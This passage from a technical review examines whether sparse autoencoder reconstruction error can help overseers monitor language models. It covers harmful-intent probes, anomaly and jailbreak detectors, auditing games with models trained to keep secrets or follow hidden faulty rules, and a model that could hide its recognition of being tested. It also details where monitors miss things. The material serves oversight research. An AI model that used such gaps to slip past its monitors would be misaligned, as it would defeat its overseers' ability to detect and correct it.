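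Smith and colleagues interpret the gap as information lost in the reconstruction. That is plausible, but a probe can also fail on new prompts because it learned the wrong rule from the old ones. The reconstruction might contain everything needed to recognize the new jailbreaks, but in a direction that wasn't needed to classify the training prompts. Training another probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would show whether the information is still there.

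A second check needs no further training. For any activation, the original probe's score splits exactly into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

The last term is the part of the score that comes from the error. If it were large on the disguised harmful prompts and near zero elsewhere, the error would contain what this overseer needs.

If harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, such as violence, deception and the signs of a jailbreak, even a perfect dictionary would spread it over many latents. Smith and colleagues consider this possibility, and also that the dictionary may lack some of the necessary concepts or represent them badly. They suspect that several of these causes contributed.

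### More tasks and harder conditions

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compares SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the results use the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression, which is a kind of linear probe. The competing methods worked on the activations:

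- logistic regression
- regression on the main directions of variation
- a nearest-neighbor method
- XGBoost, which combines decision trees
- a small neural network

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to these five methods would help a practitioner. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and then measured its AUC on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC, so on some of those tasks the SAE probe did worse than the method it replaced.

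They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one of the two classes rare, or mislabeling up to half of the examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings, and they generalized worse than logistic regression on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

These comparisons alone don't show whether the SAEs lost information or spread it across many latents, because the SAE probes used at most 128 latents. Probes did better with more latents, though, as one would expect if the relevant information is spread out. They also did better with SAEs that had more active latents per token, while dictionary width mattered relatively little. The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues measured behaved similarly, so missing concepts are unlikely to be the only problem.

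Sometimes the right latent was available, but the probe also used irrelevant ones. A probe trained to recognize the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on texts that differed from the training data. But for recognizing politicians, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe needed all eight latents.

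A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, argues that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. The harmful-intent results support this, since the reconstruction kept almost all the information but no single latent was reliable enough for an overseer to use.

### Rare concepts and chat

A general-purpose dictionary can lack a concept because the concept hardly ever occurs in its training data, as rate-distortion theory suggests. Ameisen and colleagues similarly attribute part of their error to dictionaries that are too small for every concept the model might know. A dictionary can also contain a latent for a rare concept but fail to activate it when the concept appears.

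Zhuo and colleagues found a case of this in their BatchTopK transcoder. To set the fixed thresholds that BatchTopK needs after training, they took, for each latent, the smallest value that survived in each of 1,000 batches and averaged these values, leaving out batches in which the latent never fired. Suppose a rare latent survived in only three batches, where it happened to be very active, and its smallest surviving values were 4, 5 and 6. Its threshold would be 5, so a later value of 3 would be set to zero even if the concept were present.

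Zhuo and colleagues say this bias is worst for rare latents. Overall, the number of active latents per token fell from 360 in training to 289 in use, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rose from 27.0% to 29.0%. That average increase is small, but rare concepts probably account for more than their share of it.

The original SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B probably also lacked concepts specific to chat. These SAEs, from the public Gemma Scope collection, were trained on the model's activations on ordinary web text formatted as user messages, with none of the model's own replies in conversation. Smith and colleagues suspected this, so they trained the SAEs further on real conversations. This closed only about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe on harmful intent. Training new SAEs entirely on chat worked about equally well.

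The extra training seems to have reorganized the latents more than it recovered lost information. The gap between the activation probe and the reconstruction probe on new kinds of prompts shrank by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's chat data made no significant difference. If the problem were only a lack of harmful requests in the SAE's training data, those prompts should have helped, though the results were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

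### Working with incomplete dictionaries

Dictionaries can be useful to an overseer despite these gaps. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a person's profession from text, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced test data, the classifier identified profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. A person then looked through the latents in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining the classifier after this edit raised accuracy to 93.1%, as good as training on balanced data.

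Any gender information left in the errors was evidently too little to keep the classifier relying on gender. But gender is a common concept with many clear signs in text, so a dictionary is more likely to have latents for it than for an unusual kind of deception.

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a released model, Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. About 235 latents were active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. In this study and a companion paper, they traced how the model plans ahead, refuses requests and makes up facts. They checked their explanations by changing latents in the original model. For example, when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6 in the problem 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. These latents mattered to the answer, even though the reconstruction missed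 more than a fifth of the activity on average.

Ameisen and colleagues published the average size of the error and included error nodes in their graphs, so readers can examine the error on particular prompts. But they focused on cases where attention was not the crucial part of the computation, and they say that many other cases produced essentially useless graphs. Their successes show that a dictionary can explain some behavior of a released model, but we can't estimate from them how often it would work in an audit, where the auditor has to examine whatever prompts raise concern.

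Lindsey and colleagues propose measuring this with auditing games. Researchers train a model to have a secret, such as a hidden word or a complicated goal, and others try to uncover it with the tools under test. Because the researchers know the secret, they could also compare the reconstruction error on prompts where the secret affects the model's behavior with the error on ordinary prompts.

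## Can reconstruction error warn an overseer that the dictionary is missing something?

A large reconstruction error can warn an overseer, because it means that the dictionary has missed much of an activation. But a small error doesn't mean that the input is ordinary or that the latents explain it, since autoencoders can reconstruct some very strange inputs almost perfectly. It is also unclear how well the error picks out the inputs an overseer cares about. The most direct attempt to use the error adds it to a measure of how surprising the latents are, and nearly all of the resulting score seems to come from the latents.

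### A score for unusual inputs

If an input is unlike anything in an SAE's training data, the reconstruction may get worse, or the SAE may need more latents than usual. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, so the first term is 1 for an activation with a typical error. In the second term, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it was active. Rare latents add more, so a latent with a value of 3 adds about 6.6 if it is active on one example in ten and about 20.7 if it is active on one in a thousand.

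Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs that penalize the sum of the latent values. TopK SAEs activate the same number of latents on every input, so a warning would have to come from the error or from which latents are active.

Suresh and colleagues first tested the idea on a GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories contain practically no typos, so misspelled words are new to the model. The model also reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the text is divided into tokens. They altered words by swapping neighboring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing capitalization. When every word had a typo, a story activated nearly 30% more distinct latents at layer 6 than the clean version did.

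The energy score was also good at distinguishing stories with typos from clean ones. The table gives the AUC for the energy score and two older measures. Mahalanobis distance is an activation's distance from the average, scaled by how much activations normally vary in each direction. It doesn't require an SAE.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
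| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The number of active latents at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B rose as typos lowered the model's performance. Typos in 5% of the words cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%. An overseer would want to know whether the questions that activated the most latents were the ones Llama got wrong, but Suresh and colleagues compare averages at each typo rate, which can't show that.

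### How much of the score comes from error

The published scores allow an estimate of each term's contribution. Clean stories had an average energy score of 527.9. Since the error term is 1 for an activation with the median error, the latents must account for nearly all of this score.

The same seems true of the increase caused by typos. With typos in half the words, the average score rose by about 41, to 568.7. If the error term alone were responsible, the average error would have had to grow by 41 times the median error. If the median error were 5% of an activation's squared length, that increase would be about twice the squared length, and the SAE would do worse than if it returned all zeros.

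Suresh and colleagues say that their scaling makes the two terms comparable, which doesn't fit these figures unless they calculated the published scores differently. They also report that reconstruction error rises with typos and on Shakespeare's writing, but they never test how well error alone separates unusual text from ordinary text. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that unusual text activates more surprising latents, but much weaker evidence about reconstruction error.

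Their jailbreak detector didn't use reconstruction error. They gave Llama 9,938 jailbreak prompts, of which 4,571 succeeded, and examined the latents on the last token of each prompt. Among the 100 latents most correlated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Some difference was guaranteed because they chose these latents for their correlation with success. A detector based only on latent counts classified 67.8% of the prompts correctly, while always answering "unsuccessful" would have been right about 54% of the time. Every prompt was a jailbreak attempt, so the result doesn't show whether the detector could find jailbreaks among ordinary requests.

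Two other recent detectors also do not use the reconstruction error. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) each present a detector for images unlike an image classifier's training data. Both detectors compare an image's active latents with the average latents for the class that the classifier predicts. The second detector had an average AUC of 0.924 on a vision transformer.

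Neither group tested the SAE's error as an alternative, but both compared their detectors with an older method, ViM. It combines the classifier's output scores with the reconstruction error of a linear code, which is the part of the activation outside the main directions of variation. ViM's AUC was 0.893 in the comparison by Karmacharya and colleagues and 0.865 in the one by Oh and colleagues, whose own detector scored 0.873. This suggests that reconstruction error may carry a useful signal about unfamiliar images, although some of ViM's success comes from the output scores.

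### Strange inputs with almost no error

A more basic objection is that an input can be very unusual and still be reconstructed without error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders, which compress and rebuild their inputs using only matrix multiplication.

A linear autoencoder with $d$ latents does best if it keeps the $d$ directions in which the training data vary most and discards the rest. Let the columns of the matrix $V$ be these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and measure all points from the average of the data. The reconstruction is then $\hat{x} = VV^\top x$. Now take any combination of the kept directions, $a = Vc$. Because $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix,

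$$\hat{a} = VV^\top V c = Vc = a$$

The error is zero for every $c$, so a point at the edge of the training data can move any distance outward along a kept direction without error.

For example, suppose every training point has two equal coordinates between −10 and 10. An autoencoder with one latent learns the diagonal line through these points. It reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, although that point is far from all the training data. The point (5, 6) is much closer to the data, but its reconstruction is (5.5, 5.5), with a squared error of 0.5. An alarm based on reconstruction error would therefore flag (5, 6) and miss (1000, 1000).

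Nonlinear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Many use units that output zero for negative inputs and are linear otherwise. Far from the training data, moving farther out often doesn't switch any more units on or off, so the network behaves linearly there. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for images that it reconstructed with low error. They found one that didn't look like any of these digits and had an error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. Whether such images turned up depended on the digits and the random starting weights. They recommend searching for such inputs before relying on an autoencoder as a detector.

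These proofs don't cover SAEs, which usually have more latents than the activation has dimensions. But SAEs have a related weakness, because a dictionary is meant to describe new inputs as combinations of familiar parts. A dictionary with 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, many of which may never be active together in training. The SAE can still reconstruct such a pair without error if the two directions are at right angles and the encoder picks the right latents. A message that combines "payroll records" with "send to a stranger" might therefore have a low error even if the two concepts had never occurred together. An overseer would have to look for the unusual combination in the latents.

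An unusual input can even be easier to reconstruct than an ordinary one. *Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested neural networks and standard formats such as JPEG on corrupted photographs. It measured quality in decibels, where 10 more means a tenth of the squared error. Clean photographs scored between about 28 and 42, depending on the strength of compression. Photographs blurred as if seen through frosted glass reached about 48, while those with heavy random noise never scored above 14. The error evidently depended less on how unusual an image was than on how much detail it contained, which blurring reduces and noise increases.

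Even on ordinary inputs, a low error doesn't guarantee that the latents are a reliable explanation. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting weights, and the SAEs explained about 99.6% of the variance. They ranked the latents by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. On average, 47 of the top 50 latents in one SAE had no close match in another. This happened because massive activations create a dominant direction, which each SAE divided among its latents differently. When Delisle and Tan handled that direction separately, at least 73% of the top latents had a match in each of the affected models.

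### Error and how common an input is

An error alarm rests on the idea that the error is large where data are rare. For one family of autoencoders, theorists have worked out what the error measures, and it is something slightly different. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, studied autoencoders that train in a way similar to removing a small amount of random noise from their inputs. They showed that the reconstruction captures the slope of the logarithm of the data's density. This contradicts the earlier view of the error as an "energy", a quantity that is low where data are common and high where they are rare. *Image Segmentation by Iterative Inference from Conditional Score Estimation* (2017) gives the relation as a formula, with $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise and $p(x)$ for the density of the data at $x$:

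$$\hat{x} - x \approx \sigma^2\, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x}$$

The approximation becomes exact as the noise shrinks to zero, provided the autoencoder has enough capacity, examples and training time. The reconstruction moves each input toward more common ones, in a direction that increases the log-density. The length of the move depends on how steeply the log-density rises at that point, not on how high it is.

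For data with a single bell-shaped peak, the difference doesn't matter. The slope gets steeper with distance from the peak, so rarer inputs have larger errors, as *On the relation between statistical learning and perceptual distances* (2021) points out. But the slope can also be zero at the bottom of a valley, as the review *Representation Learning* (2012) notes.

Suppose the data form two equal bell curves with variance 1, centered at −3 and 3. Halfway between them, at 0, the density is about 45 times lower than at either peak, but the error is zero because the density curve is flat there. Inputs near 4 are about 27 times as common as inputs near 0, yet their error is clearly larger because the curve is steep there.

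The formula doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because they train on activations without added noise and have to satisfy a sparsity rule. But it does mean we can't assume that an SAE's error measures how rare an input is.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate alarm produces mostly false alarms when the inputs of concern are rare. Suppose an overseer monitors a million prompts, 1,000 of which are of concern, and the alarm flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 800 prompts of concern, misses the other 200, and flags 49,950 harmless ones, so only about 1.6% of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

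These invented rates are a little better than the two image detectors' rates on a vision transformer. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, the detector of Karmacharya and colleagues caught an average of 74% of unfamiliar images and that of Oh and colleagues caught 59%. Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless, such as a poem or a question in Polish that is unlike the training data.

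False alarms can make a sensitive detector unusable in practice. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that works on raw activations, usually those at the last token of the prompt. A version that averaged the activations over all tokens missed fewer text attacks but falsely flagged more than 80% of harmless text.

A weak alarm can still help if a better check follows it. Suppose the overseer sends the 50,750 flagged prompts to a probe that recognizes 90% of the prompts of concern and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 720 prompts of concern and 500 harmless ones remain, so 59% of the final flags are correct. But this calculation assumes that the alarm and the probe make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same harmless prompts, the probe removes far fewer false alarms.

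### What an overseer can do with uneven error

The simplest step is to report the error for each input and each category of input, as well as the overall average. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced the public SAEs for Gemma 2, did this for broad categories of text by measuring how much substituting reconstructions raised the model's loss on different parts of a large text collection. The increase was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, probably because the SAEs had trained mostly on English. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained for a specific domain explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs. A general-purpose dictionary can therefore leave out much more of a specialized subject than one trained on that subject.

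An overseer would need categories closer to decisions, such as refusals, requests for permission and an agent's choice of tool. Each category should also have its own alarm threshold. If the typical error were 5% on English and 12% on Polish, a single threshold of 10% would flag most Polish text and hardly any English, whatever the text was about.

A second step is to treat conclusions as weak when they depend on badly reconstructed tokens. If the reconstruction misses half of the activation on a word, an explanation based on that word's latents may leave out the real cause. This is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether explanations are wrong more often when the error is large. Ma and colleagues came closest, but they left the error in the model's computation, so their experiments couldn't show how often an explanation misses a cause that lies in the error.

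The overseer could also send badly reconstructed inputs to a probe on the raw activations. Researchers have tested such probes extensively, and they can work very well, but none of the experiments described here used SAE error to choose which inputs to probe. An overseer who has a suitable linear probe may not need to choose, because the probe takes far less computation than an SAE and can run on every input. Error would be more useful for problems that nobody has built a probe for.

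In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) came closest to testing whether inputs can be flagged when the problem isn't known in advance. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. Their main detectors learned only from easy questions that the models answered normally, and then had to flag harder questions on which the models followed the faulty rule.

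On Llama 3.1 8B, one detector counted the active latents that had never been active on the trusted questions, and its average AUC was 0.737. Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations did about as well, at 0.741. The two succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.99, so using one to check the other would probably add little. Results varied greatly between tasks. The average AUC across all the detectors was 0.93 for addition but only 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule for both. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use.

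They didn't test reconstruction error, and it might flag different inputs. But Engels and colleagues found that a linear probe on the activation can predict most of the variation in error size, so a monitor on the raw activations might already give much of the same warning.

The last option is human review, which is also untested as a response to high error. A reviewer could tell from the error which tokens the dictionary reconstructed badly, but not what it missed. The latents would be least reliable on those tokens, so the reviewer would have to rely mainly on the text and on what the model did next.

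## Can training move the error away from decisive inputs?

Training can move the error away from content that affects the model's output, at least on average. In GPT-2, SAEs trained on the model's predictions damaged its output less than half as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. It is much less clear whether training can reduce the error on the particular inputs that matter most for a decision, because the studies described here mostly report averages over ordinary text. Researchers have tried changing how many latents each input gets, what the SAE is trained to preserve, which data it trains on, and how it selects latents.

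### Sharing latents between tokens

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, so an obvious remedy is to let hard tokens have more. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats this as a problem of dividing a limited supply. A batch of $B$ tokens and a dictionary of $F$ latents allow $BF$ pairings of a token with a latent, and the SAE may activate at most $M$ of them. Ayonrinde proposes two ways to choose the pairings:

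- Mutual Choice, much like BatchTopK, activates the $M$ highest scores in the whole batch.
- Feature Choice gives each latent a quota and activates it on the tokens where it scores highest.

On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both preserved the model's predictions better than TopK at the same average number of active latents.

Some of the saving comes from the token that marks the start of a text. Its activation is the same every time, so one latent could in principle rebuild it, and the SAE used only about 10 on it. This frees few latents for the other tokens. If those used about 100 each, the 90 saved would add fewer than two latents to each of the other 63 tokens in one of Ayonrinde's passages.

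A shared budget also keeps the latents with the highest scores, which may not be the ones that matter most. Ayonrinde concedes that a weakly active latent can be critical in some contexts and that current SAEs have difficulty capturing it. Suppose an agent is about to delete some files, and the latents for the file names score between 5 and 8 while the one for "without permission" scores 0.5. With a cutoff of 1, the token may keep plenty of latents but lose the "without permission" latent, which an overseer needs.

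Feature Choice helps rare concepts more, because every latent fires in every batch and so keeps learning. Even its largest SAEs, with 34 million latents, had no dead latents (ones that never fire). But a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 would be absent from about 98% of Ayonrinde's 1,536-token batches, and in those batches its latent would have to fire on something else. Ayonrinde notes that batches must be large enough for each latent to be needed every few batches.

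Any cutoff can also make an explanation depend on wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies what happens to TopK latents when someone paraphrases the text. A latent that barely makes the cutoff in one version can miss it in the other because another latent scores higher. The reconstruction error may hardly change, since latents near the cutoff have similar scores, but an overseer watching for that latent would miss it.

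### Budgets based on the complexity of the text

Another approach sets the budget before the SAE encodes the input. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini score passages from 0 to 10 for complexity. The score combines vocabulary, sentence structure, density of concepts, specialized knowledge, logical structure and reliance on outside context. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation on a passage's last token. If $c$ is the predicted score, the number of latents is

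$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

A passage with a predicted score of 3.2 gets 95 latents, and one with a score of 9.2 gets 298. The probe is trained first, then the SAE with the probe fixed, and finally both together, with a penalty that keeps the probe close to its original weights.

In an example from Pythia-160M, the number of active latents rose from 103 on the simplest passages to 394 on the most complex. The formula allows at most 320, so the example probably used different settings.

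AdaptiveK had lower squared error and explained more variance than seven other kinds of SAE, including TopK and BatchTopK, with similar numbers of active latents. But all eight were trained on 250,000 activations, whereas the SAEs in a standard benchmark were trained on 500 million. AdaptiveK may learn faster from little data but be no better than the others when trained on more.

There is also some reason to doubt that the variable budget caused the improvement. Yao and colleagues changed how steeply the budget rises with complexity in Gemma 2 2B:

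| Latents per passage | Average | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 143 to 225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 96 to 291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 58 to 315 | 232 | 74.2% |

Widening the range barely changed the variance explained, even though the average number of latents also rose, which should have raised it by itself. This suggests that matching the budget to complexity did not help much.

These are averages, and the finest breakdown is by position in the text. In Gemma 2 9B, the average match in direction between activation and reconstruction was nearly the same at positions from 10 to 1,000 (cosine similarities of 0.954 to 0.957). Yao and colleagues don't compare the error on decisive passages with the error on ordinary ones.

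Complexity is probably a poor guide to which inputs matter for decisions. "Delete the backups" is simple by all six standards GPT-4.1-mini applied, so AdaptiveK would tend to give it few latents. A dense paragraph of legal boilerplate would get many, even if nothing depended on it. Text that is hard to read also doesn't necessarily produce an activation that needs many latents.

### Training on the model's predictions

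Another remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction during training and ran the rest of the model. They kept the model's own weights fixed. The loss was the KL divergence between the original and new predictions plus a sparsity penalty, with no squared-error term.

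For small errors, KL divergence is approximately a weighted squared error:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top F e$$

The matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Suppose an activation has a component of size 3 in a direction with weight 0.01, and a component of size 1 in a direction with weight 1. If the SAE can represent only one of them, the two objectives lead to opposite choices:

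| Component kept | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The larger one (best for squared error) | 1 | 0.5 |
| The smaller one (best for predictions) | 9 | 0.045 |

Here, training on predictions leaves nine times as much squared error but does about a tenth of the damage. This is the weighted code from rate-distortion theory, except that the weights come from the model.

Braun and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, in the direction along which activations before layer 10 vary most. The activations' component along this direction is extremely large on the first token of a text, but its exact value hardly matters on later tokens. Replacing it on those tokens with the value from another text produced a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions.

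An ordinary SAE reconstructed this component faithfully even though later layers mostly ignore it. That SAE had 593 latents in a cluster of directions that pointed partly away from the component, while an SAE trained with a variant of the prediction loss had only 2. This training moved error into the component, which the second SAE reconstructed almost perfectly on the first token but poorly on later ones, where the correlation with the true value was 0.26.

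The variant adds the squared errors at all later layers to the loss. This table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Trained to preserve | Active latents | Increase in loss (nats) | Length of reconstruction, as a share of the activation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69 | 0.14 | 92% |
| Predictions | 28 | 0.14 | 31% |
| Predictions and later activations | 37 | 0.12 | 56% |

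With equal numbers of active latents, both prediction-trained versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE. Their reconstructions can be so short because GPT-2 rescales activations before each layer uses them, so direction matters more than length. (The lengths in the table leave out the first token of each text.)

This makes the size of the error nearly useless as a warning. If a reconstruction is 31% as long as the activation, the error must be at least 69% as long, so its squared length is at least 47% of the activation's. A threshold set for ordinary SAEs would flag almost every token. An overseer using a prediction-trained dictionary would have to monitor the change in the output instead.

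### What a loss on predictions can miss

The SAE might also learn a direction that makes a later layer produce the right word, even though the original model reaches that word in another way. The SAE's latents would then explain the model with the SAE inserted, but not the original model.

Braun and colleagues found two signs of this when they trained SAEs on predictions alone. The activations at later layers differed much more from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions.

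Adding the squared errors at later layers largely fixed both problems. The later activations became about as accurate as with an ordinary SAE, and the latents became similar across seeds. These latents scored at least as well as ordinary ones on automated tests of interpretability. Prediction-trained SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

The prediction loss protects some information that the model saves for later. It covers every token in a passage, so if an error on "keys" spoils the choice between "is" and "are" several words later, the loss increases. But it doesn't protect information that has no effect on the output on the training text. Suppose a model recognizes when it is being tested, but answers ordinary questions the same way regardless. The SAE could drop this recognition without increasing the loss, although an overseer would very much want to know about it. Training an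 ordinary SAE would at least favor keeping the recognition if it made up a large enough part of the activation.

The loss is still an average. If one token in 10,000 is decisive and losing its content raises the loss there by 3 nats, the average rises by 0.0003 nats. The SAEs in the table raised it by several hundred times as much. Training therefore barely penalizes an error on a rare decisive token, even one that would reverse the decision. Braun and colleagues tested on ordinary web text and reported averages, so their results don't show what happened on such tokens.

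### Cheaper ways to use the output

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept squared error as the loss but changed how TopK chooses latents. They found that the effect of changing an activation by a given amount can vary a thousandfold with the direction of the change. Their SAE therefore ranks latent $i$ by

$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\big)$$

where $z_i$ is its usual score, $d_i$ its dictionary direction and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss. They set $\beta$ to 100,000 because the products $d_i \cdot g$ are tiny, typically about 0.00002 to 0.00003. A latent with a score of 5 and a product of 0.00001 gets a rank value of 10. One with a score of only 1 but a product of 0.0001 gets 11 and takes precedence.

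On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this method had about the same reconstruction error as TopK and raised the model's loss slightly less. That small gain may be partly an artifact, because the gradient depends on which token came next. The choice of latents can therefore convey information about that token, as in the SAE of Zeng and colleagues that appeared to improve the model's predictions. The gradient is also unreliable on an activation plateau.

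Olmo and colleagues also had three people rate how interpretable latents were, without knowing which SAE each came from. The raters found the gradient-based latents about as interpretable as TopK latents, and latents from SAEs trained on predictions slightly less interpretable. Braun and colleagues got results a little more favorable to prediction training from automated tests, which they ran on the version that also preserves later activations.

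Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and brought in the predictions only for the last 25 million tokens, typically between 0.5% and 10% of the training. The loss in this final stage was

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big)$$

with $\alpha$ adjusted on every batch so that both terms had the same size. This cut the damage to the model's loss by 20% to 50% in tests on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. In Gemma, it generally matched or beat training on predictions from the start, except with only 20 active latents.

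Several other small corrections gave similar improvements, and combining them added little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary training leaves a common error that is easy to correct. One correction changed the SAE's weights only by rank-two matrices and still achieved more than half of the improvement. Such a small change could hardly add many missing concepts. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from correcting a simple error shared by many tokens, which may do little for a rare concept on a decisive token.

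The results on other tests were mixed. For SAEs with a penalty on latent values, the extra training made it easier to detect concepts from a few latents and to change one fact about a city without changing others. It made the latents worse for removing unwanted associations from a classifier, such as the one between gender and profession. Karvonen hopes the method will reduce the influence of error nodes in circuits, but Lindsey and colleagues saw a small change in the opposite direction when they further trained a GPT-2 transcoder on predictions.

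*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves the SAE unchanged and adjusts the language model to work better with the reconstructions. Karvonen found this slightly less effective than training the SAE further. It also has a drawback for oversight, because the adjusted model isn't the one in use unless its developer deploys it.

### Training on different data

Adding training text that resembles the decisive cases should help an SAE learn concepts that are rare elsewhere, and the gains that *Resurrecting the Salmon* found in single domains support this. The SAE would probably reconstruct everything else less well, because its dictionary has a fixed size and latents used for the new concepts are no longer available for others.

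The harmful-request experiment by Smith and colleagues is the closest thing to a test on inputs that matter to an overseer. Further training on chat data recovered only a little of what the reconstruction had lost, so there is little reason to expect that more relevant data will be enough.

Another option is to keep the first SAE and train a second one on its error. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The two parts were about equally large, so adding both new reconstructions to the original one would remove roughly two fifths of the error. For example, an FVU of 20% would fall to about 11%.

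The overseer would then have three lists of latents to read for each token. Engels and colleagues designed the experiment to compare the two parts of the error, so they didn't check whether a single SAE with the same total number of active latents would do as well. They also report only average error. A second SAE could help much more if it were trained on the errors from a particular kind of decision, but this experiment can't show that.

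### Searching for better latents

Choosing better among a dictionary's existing latents would remove only a little of the error, judging by results from Engels and colleagues. They replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that starts with no latents and adds the one whose direction best matches the remaining error. The search then adjusts the values of the chosen latents to reduce the error, and repeats both steps until it has used as many latents as the encoder did on that token.

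Engels and colleagues suspect that the search mainly corrects simple mistakes, such as latent values that are too low. The original reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, which fits this explanation. The search also minimizes squared error, an objective that doesn't specifically favor restoring what a decision depends on.

Using information from earlier in the network worked somewhat better. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components predicted between 6% and 10% of the total error at layer 20. This could help an overseer trace some of the error back to latents in those SAEs, but most of it remained unexplained.

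### Using one layer to reconstruct the next

*ReSAE* builds the connection between layers into training. Much of what a layer contains comes unchanged, or nearly so, from earlier layers, and ordinary SAEs learn to represent it again at each one. ReSAE first fits a linear prediction of the later activation from the earlier one, then trains the later SAE only on the remainder:

$$r = x_{\text{later}} - (A\,x_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

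To reconstruct the later activation, it applies the same prediction to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adds the SAE's output.

In Pythia-1.4B, this method explained 78% to 86% of the variance, depending on the number of latents, while ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90%. But it preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced four layers at once and each SAE received the original activations. With 320 active latents per layer, the loss rose from 2.26 to 2.40 nats.

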